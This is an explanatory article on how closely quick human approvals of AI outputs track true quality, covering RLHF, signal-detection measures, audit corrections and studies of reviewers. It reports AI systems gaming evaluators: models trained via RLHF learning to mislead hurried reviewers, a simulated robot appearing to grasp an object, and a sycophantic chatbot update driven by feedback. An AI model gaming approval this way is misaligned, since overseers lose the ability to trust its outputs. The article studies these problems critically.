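# How well quick human approval of AI outputs tracks their true quality

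## What is a quick approval, and what is it used for?

A quick approval is a person's favourable judgment of an AI output, made in seconds or minutes without a full check. People routinely give one when they click a thumbs-up under an answer, vote for the better of two replies, accept a line of code, merge a change to a program or let a command run. AI companies collect these judgments in large numbers and use them to train models, rank them and help decide which to release. In doing so, they assume that the outputs people approve are mostly good, and this assumption can fail in ordinary ways.

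Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that finds the second-largest value in a list. A reviewer tries it on 3, 1, 2 and gets 2, then on 10, 40, 20 and gets 20, and approves it. But the program only sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item, so on 5, 5, 1 it returns 5, when the second-largest value is 1. The reviewer judged both tests correctly, but two tests were too few to reveal the error.

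Real cases are similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes to judge a model-written program and let them run it on their own inputs. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. One program in the main study passed all four of its reviewer's tests, and the reviewer was fully confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the complete test set for that problem. The complete set is the gold label here, the best available verdict on whether an output is correct or secure. Gold labels can also come from experts working without a time limit, or from an error that the experimenters planted.

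### The main forms

The forms of approval differ in how long they take and, more importantly, in what the person sees when deciding. The times below are rough.

| Form | Time it takes | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | One click, on top of however long the reading took | The answer and the conversation before it |
| Vote between two answers | Perhaps a minute | Both answers side by side, usually with nothing to check them against |
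| Accepted code suggestion | One key press | A few proposed lines and the code around them |
| Merged pull request (a proposed change to a code base) | Anything from under a minute to many hours | The changed lines, a description and often the results of automatic tests |
| Allowed command | One click or key press | The text of the command, before it has had any effect |

Wen and colleagues give the one-minute vote as an example, not a measurement. They have in mind sites such as Chatbot Arena, where members of the public type a prompt, read replies from two models and pick one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, and companies cite their rankings in advertising. Pull requests differ from the other cases in the list because a reviewer may do a full check by reading every changed line and running the result. A merge counts as a quick approval only when the reviewer skips that work.

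Each accepted suggestion or allowed command matters little, but there are very many of them. For example, the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that this feature handles over 400 million requests a day, though for many of them the programmer sees no suggestion.

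Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's machine, use permission prompts. Anthropic's agent originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day for one developer, and that users approved 97% of the prompts. When the agent presented a whole plan, the same population of users rejected 39%. Anthropic grants that most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people pay a different kind of attention to a plan than to one of many commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have started by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews each action in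 the user's place.

Users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google runs for its own developers. The 372 regular users in the sample produced about 36,000 conversational turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers' explanation is that people in the middle of a task have no reason to stop and grade the tool.

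Who gives such brief feedback seems to depend on the channel. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, drew on 42,857 thumbs ratings from October 2024, of which 75.7% were positive. The paper notes that people who click are a self-selected group and that the conversations they rate may be unusual. Typed messages tend to be more negative than positive. Nam and colleagues automatically classified the tone of the developers' follow-up messages and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which annotated two public collections of chat logs by hand, also found praise rare and complaints frequent in later turns. This makes sense, because users have to write again after a bad answer but can leave after a good one. These are different products with different users, so the comparison is only rough.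 Still, it would be wrong to read the 75.7% as the share of Claude's answers that were good, or the developers' complaints as a sign that most of their assistant's answers were bad.

Companies still use these clicks to evaluate and train models. In a 2025 post about an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, OpenAI explained that it tests promising models on a small number of users before release and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. In an earlier statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

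### How approvals train a model

The standard method for training a model on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games, before anyone applied it to chatbots. RLHF has three steps.

First, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer on average. A task took between half an hour and five hours of human time in total.

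Next comes the reward model, a separate network that learns to predict those judgements. It assigns a score r to each clip, and the scores translate into a predicted chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring output's chance is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, with games in place of judgements.

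Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for slips and lapses of attention, but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction. If reviewers regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitting procedure treats this like any other preference and gives confidence a higher score.

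In the last step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's behaviour to raise the predicted score. The reward model stands in for a person because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, more than anyone could judge. People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of it. While the system trains, people keep judging clips of its newest behaviour, and the reward model learns from those judgements too. When the researchers instead collected all the judgements at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which produced endless rallies.

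Five-second judgements seem to work well when the clip shows everything that matters. On the simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed. In the game Qbert, the system trained on human judgements never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

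With language models the procedure is the same, except that people compare written answers. Wen and colleagues, for example, fitted one of their reward models to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Some companies skip the reward model and train directly on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea behind Cursor's Tab feature with a simplified scheme in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion's average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion above that threshold and show nothing below it. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Neither the scheme nor the reported results take into account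 whether the accepted code was correct.

### True quality, hurried approval and predicted approval

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse in discussions of RLHF. True quality is whether the answer is right or the program works. Measuring it usually takes several experts without a time limit, or a thorough set of tests, which is too expensive to do at scale. Hurried approval is what an individual reviewer decides in limited time. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of what such a reviewer would decide, and it is the only one of the three that training raises directly.

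Errors can therefore arise because the reward model predicts the reviewer's judgment badly or because the reviewer judges the output badly. More data and larger reward models help only with the first kind of error, since even a perfect imitation of a hurried reviewer would approve everything the reviewer wrongly approves.

While preparing their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they built a crude substitute that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the substitute correlated with real reviewers at 0.59, close to the reviewers' correlation with one another of 0.63. Actual correctness correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted a reviewer's approval better than being correct did. The study had only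 ten reviewers, all students, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the ordering is what one would expect of people who write two or three simple tests and stop. The discussion of training below covers what happened when the researchers trained a model against this substitute.

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the method it developed with Christiano, describes an early version of the problem. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the evaluators judge depth.

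### Approval as the goal and approval as evidence

Whether the difference between approval and true quality matters depends on the task. If someone asks for a warmer version of an email and finds the new version warmer, that more or less settles whether the edit worked. The recipient may disagree, and the sender may change their mind tomorrow, but there is no hidden fact about warmth for experts to discover. For tone and taste, approval is part of quality. The backflip that Christiano's team taught a simulated robot is similar. OpenAI called it simple to judge but hard to specify, and human approval was close to being the goal itself.

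Whether a proof is valid, a program handles every input, or a drug is safe at a certain dose doesn't depend on what people think. In tasks like these, a person's approval is evidence about quality, and its strength depends on what the person checked. These are the tasks where it makes sense to ask how well quick approval tracks the truth.

Much of the industry's own writing moves between the two cases without distinguishing them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards, producing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". That argument depends on the reward meeting this condition, but users want code that works, and their reactions record only whether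 they believed at that point that it did. Cursor also tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the code base, which is a better sign than a click, though an edit with an undiscovered security hole would stay too.

The criteria developers use to pick a signal can have the same blind spot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chatbot on the heart reactions that users attach to its replies. It uses hearts because they are plentiful enough overall (though few replies get one), easy to read as positive, and correlated with users' long-term satisfaction, measured by things like whether they keep coming back. Those may be the right criteria for a companion in small talk, but none of them concerns whether a reply was true.

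Nam and colleagues are more careful about their own measure, noting that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they did not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. They consider this a basic difficulty for any evaluation that relies on feedback. The problem is worst when a single output has some qualities the user can judge and others they can't. For example, a worried patient can easily judge the manner of a reply but usually not its medical content, and has only one button to rate both. A thumbs-up for kindness looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for accuracy, so a reward model fitted to enough of them will reward kindness whether or not the medical content is right.

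## How is the gap between approval and true quality measured?

Measuring the gap requires both a quick human verdict and a gold label for each output. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, of which 120 are correct. Reviewers who have a few minutes per program approve 108 of the correct ones and 36 of the 80 wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 108 | 36 | 144 |
| Rejected | 12 | 44 | 56 |
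| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The reviewers approved 72% of the programs and 60% were correct, so the approval gap (the share approved minus the share correct) is 12 percentage points. Their false approval rate, the share of wrong programs that they approved, is 36 out of 80, or 45%. Their false rejection rate, the share of correct programs that they rejected, is 12 out of 120, or 10%. They misjudged 48 of the 200 programs, an error rate of 24%. Of the programs they approved, 75% were correct.

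To see how these numbers fit together, let c be the share of outputs that are correct, F the false approval rate and R the false rejection rate. Approvals consist of the correct outputs that reviewers didn't reject and the wrong ones that they let through:

approval rate = c × (1 − R) + (1 − c) × F

Subtracting c from both sides leaves the gap:

approval gap = (1 − c) × F − c × R

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12.

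The gap can mislead on its own because wrong approvals raise it and wrong rejections lower it, so the two can cancel out. If the reviewers had misjudged 36 correct programs and 36 wrong ones, they would have approved 120 programs, the same number as were correct. The gap would be zero, even though they would have misjudged 36% of all the programs and 30% of the ones they approved.

The gap also depends on how good the model is. With the same reviewers and the same F and R, the gap is −4.5 points for a model that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that is right about 82% of the time. The chance that an approved program is correct also changes, from 95% for a model that is right 90% of the time to 33% for one that is right 20% of the time. A gap measured on one model therefore can't simply be applied to another, even if the reviewers behave the same way.

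Suppose the developers update the original model and reviewers approve 52 of the 80 wrong programs instead of 36, with everything else unchanged. Approval rises from 72% to 80%, which would look like progress to anyone who tracked only approvals, but the model still gets 120 programs right. The gap grows to 20 points, the false approval rate to 65% and the error rate to 32%, while the share of approved programs that are correct falls to 67.5%. This is why Wen and colleagues report correctness, approval, error rate and false approval rate (which they call "false positive rate") for every model they test.

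### Sensitivity and the approval threshold

A reviewer may approve a wrong program because they can't see the fault, or because they approve nearly everything. The false approval rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes them by combining that rate with the rate at which the reviewer rejects correct programs.

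The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer a single impression of how right it looks. Correct outputs look more right on average, but a neat wrong program can look better than a clumsy correct one. The impressions from correct and wrong outputs therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer approves any output that looks better than some threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. At a d′ of zero the reviewer can't tell correct from wrong at all. The threshold has a position of its own, which can be measured from the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas. With H for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer approves (1 − R), and t for the threshold, they are:

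d′ = z(H) − z(F)

t = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Most papers write the threshold as c, but here it is t because c already stands for the share correct. A negative t means the reviewer is lenient, and a positive t means the reviewer is strict.

The reviewers in the example approved 90% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. Their d′ is 1.28 − (−0.13), or about 1.41, and their threshold is −0.58, which is lenient. Stricter reviewers who are equally good at telling correct programs from wrong ones might approve 91 of the correct programs and 19 of the wrong ones. They would also make 48 errors and have a d′ of about 1.41, but their gap would be −5 points instead of +12. Which group is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong approval puts a security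 hole into a bank's software, it may be worth rejecting 17 more correct programs to approve 17 fewer wrong ones.

After the update, d′ falls to 0.90. A lower threshold alone can't explain this. If the reviewers had kept a d′ of 1.41 and relaxed until they approved 65% of wrong programs, they would also have approved about 116 of the 120 correct ones, but they still approved 108. The simplest explanation is that the wrong programs have become more convincing. The formula for t now gives −0.83, as if the reviewers had become more lenient, but they may be applying the same standard as before, because the threshold is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when wrong outputs start to look better. Both d′ and t depend on the particular set of outputs as well as the reviewers, so neither is a fixed trait of a person.

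*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for people who oversee AI systems in high-risk settings, because features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, the readiness to report an error, or both. It treats an error as the signal to detect, while other work treats a correct output as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a "hit" is a person accepting correct advice from an AI and a "false alarm" is a person accepting wrong advice. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses the same convention for AI models that grade answers. The choice of signal doesn't change d′, but it reverses the sign of the threshold, so readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing them.

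In a small sample, a reviewer may approve every correct output they see, such as 10 out of 10. H is then 100%, and z(H) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of outputs, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

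A voter comparing two answers has to choose one, so no approval threshold applies. If exactly one answer is correct, the natural measure is how often voters pick it. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.41 would pick the correct answer about 84% of the time, but would judge single outputs correctly only about 76% of the time, even with a threshold at the midpoint. Comparing is easier because the voter sees two pieces of evidence. However, the vote produces a winner even when both answers are wrong.

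### Confidence and calibration

Researchers can also ask reviewers how sure they are. A reviewer is well calibrated if, among the outputs they call 75% likely to be correct, about 75% are. Calibration is different from sensitivity, because someone who gave every program in the example a 60% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, but their ratings wouldn't help anyone find the bad ones.

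Wen and colleagues had reviewers rate their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an undecided reviewer counted as rejecting. Researchers can use such ratings to check how well the bell curves describe the reviewers. They can move the cut-off afterwards, say by counting only 100% as approval, and get a second pair of error rates from the same judgements. If the curves fit well, d′ should be about the same for both cut-offs.

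However, the study's payment scheme can distort the ratings. For judging a program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 for one at 75%. An incorrect verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and an undecided answer earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore pays best whatever the reviewer believes. For example, a reviewer who thinks a program is 60% likely to be correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering undecided. The researchers wanted to discourage undecided answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

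A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving reviewers the best expected score when they report their true confidence. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A reviewer who is 75% confident that an answer is correct expects a penalty of about 0.19 for reporting 75% and 0.25 for reporting 100%.

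### Where gold labels come from

Gold labels have faults of their own, and these tend to run in a particular direction.

| Gold label | How it fails | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Too few tests let faulty programs pass; defective tests fail sound ones | Quality looks too high, or too low where tests are defective |
| Untimed expert panel | Experts may share the hurried reviewers' blind spots | Quality looks too high |
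| Planted error | The rest of the output may contain faults that nobody planted | Reviewers who notice those faults seem to reject correct work |
| Exploit test (a real attack on the program) | A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one proves little | Security looks too high |
| Later revert (a team undoes a change it had merged) | Many faults never come to light, though teams also undo sound changes when plans shift | Quality usually looks too high |

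Wen and colleagues used two of these. Their programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people without a time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. For questions about long passages, the gold label was the verdict of three to five people without a time limit. Of the four answers to each question, the researchers kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The false approval rate may be higher on such tempting wrong answers than on ordinary mistakes, even if every label is right.

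Weak gold labels often make reviewers look better than they are, because people often miss the same faults that the tests miss. Suppose the tests in the invented example miss 16 of the 80 wrong programs, and reviewers had approved 12 of those 16. The share of programs that seem correct rises from 60% to 68%, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4, and the false approval rate drops from 45% to 37.5%. Random mistakes in the gold labels make reviewers look worse than they are, since each one counts against a reviewer who was right.

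Planted errors give firm evidence about the false approval rate, since the experimenters know the errors are there. But planted errors can't be used to measure how often a model makes mistakes in normal use, and they may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A team can only revert a change that it merged, so reverts provide no information about the good changes that reviewers rejected.

### Correcting the approval rate with an audit

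Gold labels are too expensive to collect for every output, so researchers usually check a random subset fully and use the results to correct the approval rate for the rest. Statisticians call this double sampling. Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit it to Tenenbein, who proposed in the early 1970s to put part of a sample through an infallible classifier. They trace the finding that such a correction requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates back to 1954.

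Suppose the 200 programs in the example are a random draw from 20,000, and that reviewers approved 74% of the others. The best estimate from the audit alone is that 60% are correct. One way to use the other approvals too is to subtract the 12-point gap found in the audit from their 74% approval rate, which gives 62%. This is the basic form of a method that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced for combining a few gold labels with many machine predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out the version for yes/no verdicts from AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies to quick human verdicts.

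A better method takes into account how much an approval is worth as evidence. In the audit, 75% of approved programs were correct, and so were 12 of the 56 rejected ones, or 21%. Applying those shares to the remaining programs gives 0.74 × 75% + 0.26 × 21%, or about 61%. The same calculation can be written as:

estimate = share correct in the audit + w × (approval rate elsewhere − approval rate in the audit)

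Here w is 0.75 − 0.21, or about 0.54, so the estimate is 60% + 0.54 × 2%. If approvals carried no information, w would be zero and the estimate would use only the audit. *PPI++* (2023) added this weight because the basic method can be less precise than the gold labels alone when the quick verdicts are poor. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no verdicts and large samples, the best weight makes the estimate as precise as the data allow.

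An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for the approval rate to find c:

c = (approval rate − F) / (1 − R − F)

In the example this is (0.74 − 0.45) / 0.45, or about 64%. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any sampling error in the numerator, and the method becomes unstable as F and R approach the values they would have if reviewers were guessing. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the method is always less precise than even the basic prediction-powered method. The margins below are 95% intervals calculated from their variance formulas, and they ignore the tiny uncertainty in the overall approval rate.

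| Method | Estimate of share correct | Margin | Margin if reviewers approve 52 of the wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 60% | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Approval rate minus audited gap | 62% | ±6.6 points | ±7.3 points |
| Weighted correction | 61% | ±5.9 points | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 64% | ±12 points | ±21 points |

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), when only a small share of the outputs is audited, the weighted method saves a fraction of the gold labels roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the quick verdict and the gold label. In the example, the correlation between approval and correctness is about 0.49 and its square is 0.24, so about 152 audits combined with the approvals are as good as 200 audits alone. After the update, the correlation falls to 0.31 and the saving to about 9%. If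 the company audited half of all its outputs, these savings would be half as large.

The correlation for the programming reviewers of Wen and colleagues was also 0.49, so having similar people check each program for ten minutes would reduce the number of gold labels needed by roughly a quarter. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that an AI judge is worth using in this way if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. If the rule carries over to people, the reviewers in the example fall between these thresholds at first, and well below 0.2 after the update.

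Even these savings may not appear when there are few audits, because the weight has to be estimated from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted method beats gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 labels.

All of this assumes that the audited outputs are a random sample of the outputs in question. Auditing only complaints would make the model look worse than it is, and auditing only approved outputs would miss good work that reviewers rejected. Thumbs ratings are harder to handle because most outputs never receive one. Auditors can sample from all outputs, treat "no rating" as a third verdict, and estimate the share of correct outputs for each verdict. But when ratings are as rare as in Google's logs, they can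 make the estimate only slightly more precise than the audit alone would.

The correction also goes out of date. If the company in the example kept subtracting the old 12-point gap after the update, it would turn 80% approval into an estimate of 68% correct and conclude that the model had improved by 8 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 78% with the old error rates. The true figure is still 60%. Each new model needs a fresh audit, especially if its developers trained it on approvals, since that could change which errors people notice.

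### Sample size and blinding

An audit large enough to estimate the share of correct outputs may still be too small to measure how well reviewers catch errors. The false approval rate in the example is based on 80 wrong programs, so its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 56%. Narrowing that to 5 percentage points either way would take around 380 wrong programs, or 950 programs in total. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the total would be about 7,600. Better models therefore require larger audits to find out whether reviewers catch the remaining errors, which is one reason to plant errors.

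The number of reviewers matters as well as the number of outputs. A thousand judgements from ten people provide much less information about reviewers in general than about those ten. Wen and colleagues compared the error rates of ten programming reviewers, each of whom reviewed outputs from two models. Nine had a higher error rate on the second model, yet the p-value for the average difference was 0.049, barely under the conventional limit of 0.05.

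Blinding keeps people's expectations from biasing their judgments. Wen and colleagues didn't tell reviewers which model had produced an output. Likewise, the experts who supply gold labels shouldn't know whether a hurried reviewer approved the output. Wen and colleagues also never showed a reviewer the same question twice, since the reviewer might do better the second time. It is harder to hide from reviewers that they are in a study. People who know that researchers will check their answers, and who earn a bonus for being right, probably take more care than someone quickly approving an output during a workday. Auditing approvals that users have already given in their normal work avoids this problem.

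### Comparing two models

When companies compare a new model with an old one, a large number of votes can make a difference in approval look more conclusive than it is, because extra votes don't remove a bias that all the voters share. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on uncorrected scores from AI judges, and shows a case where a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters produces a highly significant but false finding. The same reasoning applies to hurried human votes.

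The audit methods also work for comparisons. Gao and colleagues use the difference in gold scores between two systems on the same input to correct the difference in their proxy scores. They found that neither this paired design nor one with separate inputs for each system is always more efficient in theory, though the paired design generally did better on six machine-translation datasets. How much the paired design saves depends on how strongly the differences in proxy scores correlate with the differences in gold scores. Approval might therefore be quite good at separating easy questions from hard ones, where every model fails, but of little use for deciding which of two models answered a given question better.

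False approval rates are also hard to compare between models, because two models may fail on different questions. Suppose the old model in the example gets 40 easy problems and 40 hard ones wrong. Reviewers approve 10 of its wrong programs on the easy problems and 26 on the hard ones, so its false approval rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%. A new model solves all the easy problems but makes the same 40 mistakes on the hard ones. Its false approval rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%, which makes it look much more misleading even though the only change is that it no longer makes the obvious mistakes.

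Wen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the false approval rate only on questions that both models got wrong. In the example, that gives the correct rate of 65% for each model. However, it leaves fewer outputs to compare and excludes questions that only one model got wrong, including any convincing errors the new model makes on problems the old one solved. It therefore makes sense to report the false approval rate on each model's full set of errors as well.

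## How often do readers approve wrong answers, and what sways them?

Readers approve many wrong answers even when they could have caught the error. Two studies of very different tasks both found a false approval rate of 39%. The match is a coincidence, since the studies define approval differently. Readers in both studies had more reason to check the answers than someone clicking a thumbs-up.

### How often readers miss the error

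In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked the answers by hand and found incorrect information in 52% of them. That figure is out of date, because the free version then ran on GPT-3.5, which later models have long surpassed, but the results on readers are of more lasting interest. Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted answers from the site, and they failed to recognise 39% of the wrong ones. All twelve tried out code from at least one answer, and seven looked up terms they didn't know.

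The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Their preference for ChatGPT was therefore poor evidence that an answer was correct. It doesn't show that they liked wrong answers, because the 77% depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. When the researchers asked the programmers why they had missed an error, seven of the twelve mentioned how thorough, logical and readable the answer was. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missing errors in it, but with only twelve people they could easily have missed a real one.

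Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, provide a more recent figure and also measure how often people accept correct answers. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. A short brief listing three firm requirements stayed on screen beside the assistant's reply of about 200 words. In two of the three replies, one paragraph broke a requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the brief required installation within one. Half the participants got the reply immediately. For the other half, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then wrote a reply that fit their answers.

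| | Accepted correct replies unchanged | Accepted faulty replies unchanged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |

The last two columns apply the previous section's formulas to the pooled percentages. They suggest that the questions made people more willing to approve both good and bad replies, while leaving them about as able to tell the two apart. Participants who had answered questions also spent less time reading the reply, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for those who hadn't. They felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

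These d′ values are rough because participants could also ask for a change for reasons unrelated to errors, such as disliking a hotel. Without the questions, participants rejected 61% of the faulty replies, but their written requests named the planted fault in only 38%. In the other 23%, they wanted some other change or had a vague doubt. The rejection rate therefore overstates how well participants detected the faults.

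Broken requirements were also the easier kind of error to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a statement that contradicted the sources linked beside it. Zheng and colleagues dropped such contradictions from the main study because so few people would have caught them. Most participants described themselves as careful, with 143 of the 180 saying that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

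Participants rarely changed the faulty paragraph unless they had spotted the specific problem. Those who later said they had spotted it left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing.

### Confident wording

If readers can't check an answer, they have to go by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Few participants knew the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they could then give their own answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right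 on 39% of those questions.

To measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers compared every correct answer with every wrong one and counted how often participants had more confidence in the correct one. Guessing gives 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 59% and 60%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 75% and 78% on the same questions. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right and hard cases were more common than they would be in normal use.

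In a second experiment, the same answers came with explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording, which is sensible if the wording is informative. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a model can produce confident wording whether or not that wording is justified.

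Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone also hides errors. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers marked each output for factual errors and other faults. The researchers then labelled 300 examples for each type of fault themselves to estimate the true error rates.

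The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and their undercount was larger for the assertive outputs and smaller for the cautious ones. By the researchers' labels, the cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and claimed less. Yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious outputs, so tone had reversed their ranking of the two. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also produced the labels, which is a weakness, and they describe the labels as not strictly unbiased.

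In the same study, a separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. That alone doesn't show that tone caused the high scores, since better answers may also sound more assured. An earlier experiment in the paper compared overall scores with the faults that other crowdworkers had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less.

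Readers who faulted a response on one criterion also tended to mark it down on unrelated ones. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole response and then find faults to match. A good first impression presumably makes faults harder to see.

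### Length and layout

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the pairwise measure with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that the statistics suggest is due to chance.

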